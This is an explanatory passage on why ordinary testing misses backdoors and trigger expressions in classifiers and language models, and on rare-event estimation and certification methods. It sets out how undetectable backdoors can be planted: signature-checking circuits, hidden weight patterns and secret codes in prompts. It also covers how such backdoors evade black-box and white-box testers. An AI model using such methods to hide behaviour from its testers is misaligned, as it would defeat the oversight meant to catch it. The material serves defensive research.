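In all these experiments, the researchers knew what they had planted. A tester examining someone else's model may find a suspicious pattern and have no record of how it arose. In November 2025 the security company CrowdStrike reported that DeepSeek-R1, a language model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, wrote less secure code when the prompt named politically sensitive subjects. Those subjects don't justify the change, because what a website is about has no bearing on how its code should store passwords.

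One explanation is a planted backdoor. Somebody could have added training examples in which requests that mention these subjects go with insecure code.

The pattern could also be a side effect of political training. If a developer trains a model to refuse questions about certain subjects or to give only approved answers, the model may learn to respond less helpfully whenever those subjects come up, even in a programming task. Comparing the model before and after this training would help test this explanation, since the earlier version should not show the pattern.

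Ordinary training text might also be responsible. Code near these subjects on the web could be older or worse than average, and the model could have learned the association without anyone noticing. In that case, other companies' models trained on similar text should show some of the same effect.

Or any irrelevant, emotive detail might distract a model from writing careful code, whatever the subject. A tester could check this by naming equally irrelevant subjects, some controversial in other countries and some not controversial at all. If they all had the same effect, the fault would be a general sensitivity to distraction.

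Such comparisons can rule out some causes, but even a complete record of the model's behaviour would not reveal anyone's intent. If two developers trained the same network on the same examples with the same random seed, their models would have identical weights and give identical answers, even if one developer chose the examples to do harm and the other copied them from the web without checking them. Microsoft notes that "benign failures" can produce behaviour that looks like a backdoor.

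Finding the training examples responsible would not settle the matter either. Souly and colleagues' results suggest that an outsider could plant a backdoor with a few hundred web documents, so even a deliberate backdoor may not be the developer's work. Records of who added the examples, and why, would be much better evidence. A very specific response, such as a link to a particular malicious site, would also suggest a deliberate act. The behaviour reported for DeepSeek-R1 is less specific, because language models often write insecure code. A higher rate of it on certain subjects fits an unplanned side effect at least as well as a planted rule.

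## Why ordinary testing misses these failures

Suppose the company behind the school club's moderation classifier tries a new version on 10,000 labelled messages, and every verdict is correct. The company might conclude that this version has no trigger expressions. An argument with four premises explains why that would be premature:

1. The messages that make the classifier fail are a tiny share of its input distribution.
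2. Testers draw their messages from that distribution, or write them without knowing the expression.
3. Messages that almost contain the expression get normal verdicts.
4. The expressions that make other models fail are a poor guide to this one.

If failing messages are rare and the testers don't know what they look like, the test probably won't include one. Following up slightly odd verdicts won't help if near misses get normal verdicts, and trying a list compiled for another model won't help if the expressions on it don't make this one fail. A test that finds no failures is then only weak evidence that the classifier has no trigger expressions.

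### What 10,000 clean tests rule out

Let p be the share of messages in the input distribution that the classifier gets wrong. A randomly drawn message passes the test with probability 1 − p, so n independent messages all pass with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. By convention, statisticians rule out any p that would make such a clean result less than 5 per cent likely. The largest p that remains satisfies

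(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives

n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

When p is small, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p. Therefore np ≈ 3, and

p ≈ 3/n

After 10,000 tests without a failure, the 95 per cent upper bound on the classifier's failure rate is about 3 in 10,000, by the rule of three. If people use the classifier a billion times, a failure rate at that bound would mean 300,000 failures. The true number may be far lower or even zero, but these tests can't establish that. Lowering the bound to one in a billion would take three billion tests without a failure.

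The bound covers failures from all causes together, so random testing is good at finding common triggers. If one message in a thousand contains a certain word and that word always causes a flip, about ten of 10,000 random messages will contain it. The chance that none will is about 1 in 22,000.

Ordinary testing usually misses rare combinations. Suppose "umbrella" and "piano" together cause a flip, and one message in a million contains both. The chance that none of the 10,000 test messages contains the pair is 99 per cent. A classifier without this fault would also pass, so passing is weak evidence that the fault is absent. A tester who gave the fault a 50 per cent chance before the test should lower that only to 49.75 per cent after a pass. In a billion uses, the pair would still cause about 1,000 failures.

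*Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024) shows how much sampling it takes to measure such small probabilities. Wu and Hilton studied three small language models and eight artificial input distributions, such as strings of random English words. For each distribution, they asked how often a model would choose a particular token as the most likely next one. These outputs had probabilities between one in 100,000 and one in a billion, which made them about as rare as the failures that matter here, though they were not failures themselves.

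To measure these probabilities, Wu and Hilton ran each model on about 4.3 billion random inputs per distribution. A token at the lower end of the range would appear only about four times in a sample that large. With 65,536 inputs, the limit they set for faster methods, a token with a probability of one in ten million would appear on average about once in every 150 samples. They point out that someone who sees a count of zero can't tell whether the probability is 10⁻¹⁰ or 10⁻²⁰.

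### When the tests don't match the use

The rule of three requires independent tests. If the company wrote 100 messages and made 100 slightly different versions of each, it would have 10,000 texts but far fewer independent tests. In the worst case, all versions of a message pass or fail together. The 10,000 texts then count as only 100 independent tests, and the upper bound on the failure rate rises to 3 per cent.

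The bound also applies only to inputs from the same distribution as the tests. Wu and Hilton warn that failing inputs can become much more likely when the distribution changes. If the club's drama group starts rehearsing a play about a piano teacher and her umbrella, a pair that used to occur in one message in a million may occur every day.

Zhao and colleagues found that empty answers, which are rare among ordinary responses, made up almost all of a grader's input once another model was training against it.

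How often a planted trigger appears in ordinary messages is a poor measure of its danger, because the person who planted it can type it whenever they like. A backdoor that sampling would miss may still work every time that person uses it.

### Tests that people write

Hand-written tests can include expressions that a random sample would almost never contain. Li and Liu's NotInject texts did this for words common in attacks, and Land and Bartolo knew where to look for under-trained tokens. So the premise that testers don't know the expression is too strong when they have a good theory of the cause.

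No such theory would have led anyone to test "adoptive", one of the words that Wallace and colleagues' search found.

Passing hand-written tests also doesn't put an upper bound on the classifier's failure rate, because the test messages are not a random sample from any population. Ten thousand invented messages without a failure show only that the classifier handles what their writers thought of. Adding more messages by the same writers may not tell us much more.

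### Trying every combination

If sampling is unreliable, a tester might test every possibility instead. Xu and colleagues did this for single words when they calculated κ, the share of sentences that a word can flip. Their running times indicate how long testing every pair of words would take.

On one graphics processor (GPU), checking all 1.29 million single-word changes to an average news item took 720 seconds, and checking 1,000 items took 197 hours.

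A tester replacing two words can choose two of the item's 43 places in 43 × 42 / 2 = 903 ways. With a vocabulary of 30,000 words, each pair of places allows 30,000 × 30,000 = 900 million pairs of new words. This gives about 813 billion versions of a single item, 630,000 times as many as replacing one word does. At the same speed, checking 1,000 items would take about 14,000 GPU-years.

The study used an Nvidia V100, which is now an old processor. A company with 1,000 processors, each 100 times as fast, could finish in under two months, but testing three-word replacements would take it about 58,000 years. A much larger model would also need far more computation for each text, which could cancel out the gain from faster hardware.

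This count includes every item and every position, but testing them all isn't always necessary. A trigger expression has to be reusable, and some work in almost any text. To find a pair that does, a tester could put each pair of words into the same two places in a single message. The table compares the two approaches at the speed of Xu and colleagues' processor.

| Words replaced | All positions in 1,000 news items | Each combination once, in one item |
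|---|---|---|
| 1 | 197 hours | under 20 seconds |
| 2 | 14,000 years | about 70 hours |
| 3 | 5.8 billion years | about 80 years |

The right-hand column doesn't include the effect of word order or the time needed to retest the many flips unrelated to a trigger. Even so, it shows that an exhaustive search could find a two-word trigger that works almost anywhere, at least on a small classifier. With four words, the same search would take about 600,000 years. The counting argument is therefore strongest for long combinations and for ones that work only in certain contexts.

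### Hints from near misses

Long combinations are hard to find only if incomplete ones have no visible effect. Suppose a trigger consists of three particular words in three known places, with 30,000 possible words for each place. If each correct word changes the output a little, a tester can find the words one at a time, in at most 3 × 30,000 = 90,000 attempts. If nothing happens until all three are right, the tester may have to try all 30,000³, or 27 trillion, combinations.

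Whether the tester gets such hints depends partly on whether they can see the logit or only the label. An incomplete combination may move the logit without changing the label, as "umbrella" did in the second version of the club's classifier.

Xu and colleagues' results suggest that scores are often very informative. Their gradient-based shortcut tried the most promising substitutions first and stopped after a long run of failures. For news, it put the classifier's robustness at 91.5 per cent instead of 90.9, so it found about 93 per cent of the flips. For film reviews, it found about 84 per cent.

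Their attack needed even fewer attempts. With only 50 words to try, it chose from 2,150 versions of an average news item instead of 1.29 million, yet it flipped most items. Knowing the most effective words therefore helps a lot in finding some flips, but much less in finding all of them, because nearly every word in the vocabulary can flip some sentences. The 30 most effective words account for at most about 1 per cent of all the flips that the full count found in the news items.

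These results concern single words. If a combination has an effect only when all its words are present, testing some of them would give no hint in the logits either. An accidental combination could behave this way, but there is less reason to expect no hints at all, because nobody trained the model to treat near misses normally. A backdoor's maker can train it to do that. Some planted triggers still work when pieces are missing or altered, and a tester may find one of these by trying fragments.

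### Other models' failures

Testers can easily try a list of expressions that confused other models, and because some expressions transfer between models, the list can find more failures than expressions chosen at random. But a model that passes may still fail on expressions that don't affect the others. The list helps find a backdoor only if the same person planted the same trigger in another model, or if several models were derived from one altered model.

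A random test that finds no failures is good evidence that failures are uncommon in the kind of use it sampled, but almost no evidence that the model has no rare trigger. A search for triggers that finds nothing is better evidence of that, though only for the kinds of expression it could have found. Accidental triggers often violate at least one of the four premises, which a search can exploit, but someone who plants a trigger can try to make all four hold.

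### A backdoor that no set of questions can reveal

The strongest version of the argument comes from cryptography. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) describes a bank that pays an outside firm to train a classifier for loan applications. The firm wants to sell customers a way to get any application approved by changing a few unimportant details, such as the last digits of the amount. The bank can test the classifier as much as it likes.

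In a simple version of the backdoor, an application consists of six numbers in three pairs. The firm chooses a secret rule for each pair: the count of non-negative numbers must be odd in the first, even in the second and odd in the third. An added part of the network checks these rules and decides the verdict if all three hold. An application with counts of 1, 2 and 0 satisfies only the first two rules, but changing the sign of one number in the third pair activates the backdoor.

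One random application in eight would satisfy three such rules. With 40 groups of numbers and 40 rules, only about one in a trillion would satisfy them all, but the firm could make any application do so by changing at most 40 numbers. The weakness is that anyone who examines the network can read the rules and use them.

To prevent this, Goldwasser and colleagues replace the rules with a digital signature, a standard way of proving who wrote a message. The author has a secret key, which produces a signature for each message. Everyone else has a public key, which can check a signature but not produce one. The construction works as follows:

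1. The firm trains an ordinary classifier h and generates a secret key and a public key.
2. It treats each application as three parts: the main content w, a single bit y that stands for "approve" or "reject", and a block of bits s with room for a signature.
3. It adds a circuit to the network that uses the public key to check whether s is a valid signature of w and y.
4. If the signature is valid, the network gives the verdict that y stands for. Otherwise it gives the verdict of h.
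5. To get an application approved, the firm sets y to "approve", signs w and y with the secret key, and writes the signature into s.

In symbols:

verdict(w, y, s) = the verdict encoded in y, if s is a valid signature of w and y

verdict(w, y, s) = h(w, y, s) in all other cases

If the signature has n bits, the firm changes at most n + 1 bits of the application. Each application needs a different signature because the signature depends on the rest of the application, so there is no fixed trigger expression for a tester to find and list.

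The construction is secure if nobody can forge signatures. That requires one-way functions, which are easy to compute but practically impossible to reverse. Multiplying two large prime numbers is a likely example, because no one knows a fast way for an ordinary computer to recover the primes from the product. Nobody has proved that one-way functions exist, but much of the internet's security depends on them.

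### What "undetectable" means

Goldwasser and colleagues define undetectability as a game in which a tester receives a classifier and must tell whether it has a backdoor. In the black-box version, the tester can submit any inputs and see the outputs, but can't look inside. The backdoor is undetectable if no efficient tester can do better than guessing by more than a negligible amount. "Efficient" means the tester's running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the key length n. "Negligible" means the advantage over guessing eventually shrinks faster than 1/n, 1/n², 1/n³ and so on.

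The signature construction meets this definition because the two classifiers give different verdicts only on inputs with a valid signature. A tester who found such an input would have forged a signature, which the assumption rules out. This holds whether the tester samples applications at random, writes them by hand or chooses each one based on the previous answers.

The construction also makes the other premises hold almost perfectly. A signature with one wrong bit is invalid, so an application with such a signature gets the verdict h would give it, and the tester learns nothing from the attempt. Even someone who has seen many signed applications can't sign a new one, a property that Goldwasser and colleagues call non-replicability.

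More training does not always remove the backdoor. Goldwasser and colleagues show that a network can be rebuilt as three identical copies that decide its output by majority vote. Changing any single weight affects at most one copy, so the majority stays the same. The gradient is therefore zero, and ordinary training leaves the network unchanged. However, a client who retrained the network and saw no change at all would have good reason to be suspicious.

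A tester who can look inside the network has a better chance of noticing a problem, because Goldwasser and colleagues don't try to hide the circuit that checks signatures. A tester who recognized the circuit still couldn't produce an input that activates it, but would know that something was wrong.

### Hiding a backdoor from someone who can read the weights

In the white-box version of the game, the tester gets every weight of the network. *Implementing a White-Box Undetectable Backdoor for Random Fourier Features* (2026) explains that this is a stricter requirement because a white-box tester can run every check a black-box tester can, and can also examine the inside of the model.

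Goldwasser and colleagues proved white-box undetectability only for certain small networks with one hidden layer. In their main example, each unit in that layer multiplies the input by random weights, adds a random number and takes the cosine of the result. Training changes only how the network combines these cosines into an output.

The dishonest firm uses the prescribed training method and data but draws the random weights from a distribution with a hidden pattern. Because of this pattern, adding a secret vector to any input shifts every unit's sum by almost exactly a whole number plus one half. The cosine repeats whenever the sum rises by a whole number, and an extra half reverses its sign:

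cos(2π(z + k + ½)) = −cos(2πz)

Here z is the original sum and k is a whole number. All the cosines change sign, so their weighted total does too, which flips the verdict. To distinguish these weights from truly random ones, a tester would have to solve problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. Cryptographers consider these problems hard even for quantum computers.

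This backdoor has two drawbacks. Anyone who sees an application before and after the change can subtract one from the other to get the secret vector, which works on every other application. Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026), in *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, add that someone without the secret can efficiently find adversarial examples at least as strong as the backdoor's. The proof still shows that reading all the weights may not reveal tampering, but the tampering gives the firm little that an outsider couldn't get.

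Bogdanov and colleagues' own construction avoids this problem and works for deeper networks. Its backdoor lets the trainer change an input greatly while barely changing the output, which could help a harmful item pass as harmless. The clean and altered networks have almost the same statistical distribution, so even a tester with unlimited computing power could tell them apart only slightly better than by guessing. Honest networks of this type also contain pairs of very different inputs with nearly the same output, but nobody can find them efficiently, whereas the dishonest trainer already knows some in the altered network.

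### How much applies to language models

Bogdanov and colleagues' proof doesn't cover ordinary language models, because it requires the first layer to be a fixed random matrix, and ordinary models learn their embeddings in training. The proof also requires the later layers to change their output in proportion to their input, within certain limits.

*Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models* (Kalavasis, Sotiraki and colleagues, 2024) extends white-box undetectability to language models, but under much stronger assumptions. The method converts the model into a circuit of simple logical operations and adds a second, malicious model that takes over when the input contains a secret code. It then obfuscates the circuit, rewriting it so that nobody can tell what it does by reading it, and turns the result back into a neural network.

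The proof relies on indistinguishability obfuscation, which makes any two circuits of the same size and behaviour impossible to tell apart efficiently. Researchers have proposed ways to achieve it, but Bogdanov and colleagues describe the resulting constructions as "far from practical". The honest model used for comparison must also be obfuscated in the same way. If other developers release their models without obfuscation, an obfuscated model would stand out immediately, although its developer could claim to be protecting trade secrets.

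Hiding a code is also harder in a sentence than in a loan application, which has digits that one can change without anyone noticing. Kalavasis and colleagues assume that some method can hide a code in a prompt without altering its apparent meaning. They give deliberate typing errors as an example, with the normal spelling of a word standing for 0 and a common misspelling for 1. A random 128-bit code would need 128 such words, about half of them misspelt, which any reader would notice. A spelling corrector in front of the model would also erase the code. A less conspicuous code is conceivable, but they leave its design to others and call their constructions "purely theoretical". They also leave open how to make a language model's backdoor non-replicable.

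### Backdoors taught by example

A backdoor planted only through training data has a limit that the cryptographic constructions avoid. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) considers an attacker who influences the model only through examples labelled by a secret rule. The rule determines which messages are triggers, and it may cover an unlimited number of them.

Kaneko argues that a defender with similar labelled examples can recover any rule an attacker can plant this way. If training on 500 such examples teaches the model the rule, a defender with 500 similar ones can repeat the training and get a second model that applies the rule about as well. If the rule is too hard for anyone to learn from examples, the attacked model can't learn it either.

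Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, using two secret rules of the same mathematical form. When the secret was a single position in the input, the attacker's success and the defender's recovery of the rule rose together. When the secret was fully random, recovering the rule meant solving a problem that cryptographers consider hard, and neither the attacker nor the defender did better than chance.

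The result doesn't apply to Goldwasser and colleagues' backdoors, because the firm in their example can change the network or its random numbers directly. Kaneko says that Draguns and colleagues (2024) also placed a secret rule directly in a model's weights. The result also doesn't cover training texts that an attacker has optimized, such as those Bouaziz and colleagues used.

It also helps only a defender who already has examples of triggers. Kaneko treats recovering the rule as a separate problem from discovering that a backdoor exists or finding a first input that activates it, and the proof covers only recovery. Someone who has run 10,000 tests without activating the backdoor has no trigger examples to learn from. In one of Kaneko's experiments, an existing method for reconstructing triggers supplied usable labels, but the defender needed more labels as the rules became more complex.

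## Estimating the chance of a failure nobody has seen

After 10,000 tests without a failure, the school club's moderation classifier could still have a failure rate of up to about 3 in 10,000, according to the rule of three. Rare-event estimation uses statistical methods to measure probabilities below that bound without running billions of tests. A tester may get such an estimate without learning which expression causes the failure.

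### Two ways to measure a tiny probability

Wu and Hilton define the task as estimating

P( C(M(x)) = 1 ), where x comes from D

D is an input distribution, M is the model, and C is a test that gives 1 if the model's output has a certain property and 0 if it doesn't. For the club, D could be a distribution of harmless messages, and C could give 1 whenever the classifier answers "abusive". The tester has to define D exactly, because a computer can't draw samples from "whatever the members write".

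In Wu and Hilton's experiments with rare next tokens, C was 1 if the model chose a particular target token. The three models had one, two and four layers, and the tokens in each input distribution were independent. Wu and Hilton developed their methods on four of the eight distributions and tried the other four only after the methods were final. The methods ranked in the same order on both halves, so they hadn't merely been tuned to the first four distributions.

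Importance sampling draws inputs from a different distribution, in which the failure is common, and then corrects for the change. If a text x has probability p(x) in the original distribution and q(x) in the new one, a failing text counts p(x)/q(x) instead of 1:

P(failure) = average, over texts drawn from q, of p(x)/q(x) if x fails and 0 if it doesn't

Suppose "umbrella" and "piano" each occur in one message in a thousand, independently, and the classifier fails whenever both occur. Its failure rate is then one in a million. If a tester generates messages in which each word independently has a 50 per cent chance of occurring, about a quarter will contain both words and cause a failure. To correct for the pair being more common in these messages than in real ones, the tester multiplies the fraction that fail by (0.001/0.5)² = 0.000004, which gives 0.25 × 0.000004 = 0.000001. A few hundred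 generated messages are enough to measure the failure rate this way.

The tester must know which words to make more common. Wu and Hilton find them using the model's gradients, which estimate how much each possible token would raise the target token's logit. Their first method samples tokens with higher estimates more often but still picks each token independently, so it can miss interactions, such as a logit that is high only when the last two tokens are the same. Their second method takes a random walk through complete texts, changing one token at a time, and spends more time on texts that give the target token a high logit.

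The other family of methods, activation extrapolation, can estimate the chance of failure without a failing text. The tester runs the model on ordinary random inputs and records the internal vector from which the model computes its logits. The tester then fits a probability distribution to these vectors and calculates how much of the distribution lies in the region where the target token would have the highest logit. Wu and Hilton's main version, Quadratic Logit Decomposition, splits each vector into two uncorrelated parts and combines every first part with every second part. This turns 65,536 real vectors into about 4.3 billion artificial ones. The estimate is reliable only if the two parts are independent, which is a stronger condition than being uncorrelated.

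Both importance sampling methods gave better estimates than activation extrapolation in these experiments, and all the methods beat ordinary sampling. Picking tokens independently worked better on the smaller models, and the random walk worked better on the larger ones. Wu and Hilton think this is because larger models depend more on interactions between tokens.

Importance sampling still has to find texts that fail. Wu and Hilton give the example of a model that outputs a cryptographic hash, a scrambled code computed from its input. Nobody can feasibly find an input that produces a chosen hash, but treating the hash as random gives the probability immediately. The signature backdoor of Goldwasser and colleagues would also defeat importance sampling, because finding a failing input would require forging a signature. Hilton (2025) argues in *Low probability estimation* that methods that examine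 a model's internals are more promising. His example is a model that behaves normally until it detects that the year is 2032.

### When the estimate is zero

If importance sampling finds no failing text, it estimates the chance of failure as exactly zero. Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, report that this often happened with the rarest of Wu and Hilton's target tokens, whose probabilities ranged from one in 100,000 to one in a billion. Text changes by whole tokens, so a search can't approach a failing text in arbitrarily small steps and may run out of attempts before reaching one.

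Estimates of zero also complicate the comparison between methods, because Wu and Hilton's scoring rule divides by the estimate. They therefore first adjusted each method's estimates with a formula fitted to the true probabilities, which a tester examining a new model wouldn't have.

Parulekar and Liu's own method avoids most zeros by moving through the model's internal vectors, which can change by any amount. Each vector's score is the target token's logit minus the highest logit of any other token, so the target token wins when the score reaches zero. The method works as follows:

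1. Run the model on 65,536 random inputs and fit a probability distribution to the resulting vectors.
2. Take 2,000 of the vectors and calculate their scores.
3. Set a threshold that about 40 per cent of them reach. Discard the rest and copy the survivors until there are 2,000 again.
4. Move each vector in 900 small random steps that follow the fitted distribution, and reject any step that would take it below the threshold.
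5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 until the threshold reaches zero, then multiply together the shares that survived.

If every share is 0.4, estimating a probability of one in a billion takes about 23 rounds. Each round only has to measure an event that happens two times in five.

The estimate depends heavily on the fitted distribution. Parulekar and Liu tested this with 12 target tokens on random hexadecimal strings. One of the 12 estimates was at least 1,000 times too low with their usual distribution, which makes extreme values fairly likely, compared with 11 when they used an ordinary bell curve. The method may also reach vectors that no actual text would produce.

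Parulekar and Liu replaced the scoring rule as well. If the true probability is q and the estimate is p, the penalty is

penalty = ∫ (t − q) / (t + ε)^α dt, from t = q to t = p

The small number ε keeps the penalty finite when the estimate is zero. The exponent α sets the penalty for estimating too low relative to estimating too high. At α = 1.5, an estimate ten times too low gets about the same penalty as one ten times too high. At α = 2, the penalty for the low estimate is nearly five times the penalty for the high one. For any α, an honest best estimate gives the lowest expected penalty, so statisticians call the scoring rule "proper".

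The table gives the average penalties, adjusted so that the more common tokens don't dominate. Lower is better, but penalties for the two values of α are on different scales, so only figures within a column are comparable.

| Method | α = 1.5, 1 layer | α = 1.5, 2 layers | α = 1.5, 4 layers | α = 2, 1 layer | α = 2, 2 layers | α = 2, 4 layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Importance sampling, independent tokens | 225 | 443 | 707 | 83,800 | 338,000 | 538,000 |
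| Importance sampling, random walk | 456 | 453 | 380 | 312,000 | 285,000 | 279,000 |
| Quadratic Logit Decomposition | 67 | 54 | 47 | 8 | 2,017 | 857 |
| Multilevel method | 17 | 51 | 28 | 670 | 20,500 | 4,547 |

The multilevel method did best at α = 1.5, although the two-layer result is practically a tie. Quadratic Logit Decomposition did best at α = 2 because it tends to overestimate, which that rule penalizes lightly. That bias might suit a company worried about a catastrophic failure better than one that investigates every alarm by hand.

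Quadratic Logit Decomposition also beat importance sampling in every column, whereas Wu and Hilton had ranked importance sampling higher. Parulekar and Liu had corrected a programming error in the public code for Quadratic Logit Decomposition, which improved its estimates. They also scored the raw estimates, so estimates of zero now received their full penalty. Either change could have helped reverse the ranking.

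Even the "true" probabilities are uncertain for the rarest tokens. A one-in-a-billion token appears so few times in Wu and Hilton's samples that its measured probability has a standard error of about 48 per cent. When Parulekar and Liu left out tokens that had appeared fewer than 20 times, the multilevel method no longer beat Quadratic Logit Decomposition on every model at α = 1.5. The multilevel method also takes 408 seconds per token on the two-layer model, compared with 1.3 seconds for Quadratic Logit Decomposition. These experiments don't show whether either method would work on a full-sized chatbot.

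### Raising the threshold step by step

RARETRAP applies the multilevel idea to much larger models and needs only their answers. Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) used it in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* to estimate how often a model writes an extremely long answer or keeps repeating itself. Such answers waste computing time, but they are a different kind of failure from a flipped verdict.

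1. Define the prompt distribution. A computer draws 200 random numbers from a bell curve, and a fixed formula turns them into 40 points in the embedding space of a small "surrogate" model. The token nearest to each point goes into the prompt.
2. Give 1,000 of these prompts to the model under test and measure the severity of each answer, such as its length.
3. Set the first threshold so that the most severe tenth of the answers reach it.
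4. Start from the 100 prompts behind those answers and slightly change their random numbers to make new prompts. If a new prompt's answer falls below the threshold, go back to the previous prompt. Continue until there are 1,000 again, counting repeats.
5. Set a higher threshold in the same way, and repeat until the next threshold would reach the target severity.

The estimate is the product of the conditional probabilities:

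P(target) = 0.1^k × share of the last set that reaches the target

Here k is the number of thresholds passed on the way. With three stages at 0.1 and a last share of 0.25, the result is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.25 = 0.00025. This takes 1,000 prompts for the first set and 900 for each of the next three, or 3,700 in all. A tester who drew 3,700 prompts at random would expect only about one to reach the target, which is too few for a useful estimate.

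The test of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6, at its high reasoning setting, went almost this way. The thresholds were 878, 1,719 and 8,118 tokens, and 33.5 per cent of the last set reached the target of 20,000 tokens. The estimate was therefore 0.000335, or about one prompt in 3,000.

Eshra and colleagues tested ten models with public weights on two sets of prompts. They built the first set with the surrogate Qwen3-0.6B, so the prompt distribution was the same for all ten models. For the second set, each model was its own surrogate, except for the last two in the table, which used Qwen2.5-0.5B. The table gives the estimated percentage of prompts that produce an answer of at least 20,000 tokens.

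| Model | Qwen3-0.6B prompts | Second set of prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Phi-4-reasoning | 100 | 100 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 38.5 | 99.5 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 16.0 | 35.0 |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3 | 9.0 | 1.9 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 1.8 | 30.5 |
| OLMo-3-7B-Instruct | 1.6 | 0.39 |
| Nemotron-Nano-9B-v2 | 0.93 | 54.5 |
| Qwen3-14B | 0.39 | 0.33 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 7.2 | 8.6 |
| Nemotron-3.5-Lightning | 0.13 | 0.67 |

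Several of these events aren't rare. If at least 20 of the first 200 prompts reached the target, Eshra and colleagues reported the simple percentage and skipped the later stages. This happened in 16 of their 40 evaluations of the open models, which covered both long and repetitive answers.

The estimate for OpenAI's GPT-5.4 at its highest reasoning setting was 1.31 per cent. In nearly all of its longest answers, hidden reasoning used up the whole allowance, so the user would have received no text. The estimate for Claude Sonnet 4.6 was about 40 times lower, but a safety filter blocked 73 per cent of its first prompts. A blocked prompt can't lead to a long answer, so the filter may explain some of the difference. Both companies' models chose tokens partly at random, so the same prompt might produce a long answer once and a short one the next time.

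The results also vary greatly with the prompts. The estimate for Nemotron-Nano rose from under 1 per cent to 54.5 per cent when the surrogate changed. The prompts were 40 tokens chosen by a random formula, which few users would type. Eshra and colleagues warn that their figures are "not estimates of deployment prevalence", or how often people would see the behaviour in actual use.

Eshra and colleagues checked the method by running it five times in each of four settings and comparing the averages with estimates from ordinary random sampling. All four averages fell within the 95 per cent intervals of those estimates. This agreement supports the calculation for events common enough to sample directly, but they don't claim to have validated it for much rarer ones.

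RARETRAP measures answer length, which rises gradually, so the prompts that pass one threshold are good starting points for the next. For trigger expressions, a classifier's logit could play the same role only if incomplete combinations already raised it. If they have no effect, as in a backdoor trained to ignore near misses, the method has no gradual increase to follow and may need about as many attempts as random sampling.

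### Forecasting from the worst queries

In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) instead predict how bad the worst query will be when a model handles many more queries than the tester can try. They assign each query an elicitation probability, the chance that the model shows a certain behaviour in response. A chatbot that picks its words partly at random may refuse a request 999 times and comply once, so a query can carry some risk even if the first answer was harmless.

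Let Q(n) be the elicitation probability that only one query in n reaches or exceeds. Jones and colleagues found that the largest probabilities often follow a straight line when they plot

−log(−log Q(n)) against log n

Suppose one query in 100 reaches a level of 10⁻⁸, and one in 1,000 reaches 10⁻⁴. The exponent halves when n grows tenfold. If the line continues, one query in 10,000 will reach 10⁻², and one in 100,000 will reach 10⁻¹. A tester with 1,000 queries could therefore predict that a service handling 100,000 will probably receive one that causes the behaviour about a tenth of the time. Jones and colleagues fit the line to the ten highest values in their sample, so it is sensitive to which queries the sample happens to include.

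They tested the method on several Claude models, using requests for dangerous chemical and biological information. When they used 900 queries to forecast the highest risk among 90,000, 86 per cent of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the measured value. Across all the sample sizes they tried, 72 per cent were that close. The forecasts were too low 34 per cent of the time, compared with 72 per cent for a simpler method that fitted a curve to the whole sample.

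Small risks can also add up without any single bad query. The chance of at least one failure in n queries is

1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) … (1 − pₙ)

where each p is one query's elicitation probability. If a million queries each carry a risk of one in a million, the chance of at least one failure is about 63 per cent.

The forecast assumes that future queries come from the same distribution as the tested ones, and Jones and colleagues didn't study what happens when the distribution changes. It also assumes that the worst future queries continue the pattern of the worst tested ones, which is doubtful for a trigger expression. A sample of 1,000 messages will almost certainly not contain a pair as rare as "umbrella" and "piano". Its ten riskiest messages would show only how risk grows among ordinary messages, so a line fitted through them would not predict the failure that the pair causes.

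### Replaying real conversations

OpenAI's deployment simulation tests a new model on real conversations that people had with an earlier one. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) remove information that identifies the users and have the new model write the next response. Testers check these responses for unwanted behaviour and estimate how often it will occur after release. Once the model is in use, they can check the forecast by making the same measurement on new conversations. The Decoder's *OpenAI researchers want to predict how often AI models will fail* reports that the simulation correctly predicted trends in errors 92 per cent of the time in tests with GPT-5 models.

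These estimates relate much more directly to actual use than RARETRAP's, but they can't measure failures as rare as one in a million. According to *OpenAI’s Deployment Simulation Extends Pre-Deployment Risk Assessment to Agentic Coding* (2026), the method can't measure behaviour that occurs less than once in 200,000 messages.

Old conversations also can't show how a model will handle expressions they don't contain, and they almost certainly won't contain a planted trigger that its maker has kept secret. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) presents the simulation as a supplement to targeted tests and deliberate attempts to make the model misbehave.

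### Proofs instead of estimates

A certificate is a mathematical proof, usually about a single text, that no change within a defined set will alter the label a classifier gives it. Parulekar and Liu stress that their estimates are not certificates. An estimate describes how often failures occur across a whole input distribution, and it can be wrong.

Suppose a message has ten words, and a tester lists five acceptable substitutes for each. Each word can also stay as it is, so there are 6¹⁰ versions, or about 60 million. Interval bounds cover all of them in a single calculation. For every number in a word's embedding, the tester finds the lowest and highest value among the original word and its substitutes, then carries these ranges through the network, layer by layer.

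Suppose the last layer computes

logit = 2a − 3b − 1

and the earlier layers have shown that a lies between 0.1 and 0.4 and b between 0.2 and 0.5. The logit is highest when a is as large as possible and b as small as possible, which gives 0.8 − 0.6 − 1 = −0.8. If the classifier holds back only messages with a logit above 0, none of the 60 million versions can be held back. This covers every combination of listed words, including combinations that interact.

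Interval bounds can be too wide because they treat related numbers as if they could vary separately. Suppose two units always have the same value, somewhere between 0 and 1, and the next layer subtracts one from the other. The true result is always 0, but the interval calculation gives a range from −1 to 1. Such errors can build up from layer to layer until the final range includes both verdicts. The tester then cannot certify the classifier, even though it may be safe. The problem tends to get worse in deeper networks, so bounds that settle the verdict of a small network may be useless for a large language model unless its training kept the ranges narrow.

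Randomized smoothing builds a new classifier that runs the old one on many randomly altered versions of a message and takes the majority verdict. One way to alter a message is to hide most of its words. The method doesn't require any calculations about the network's internals.

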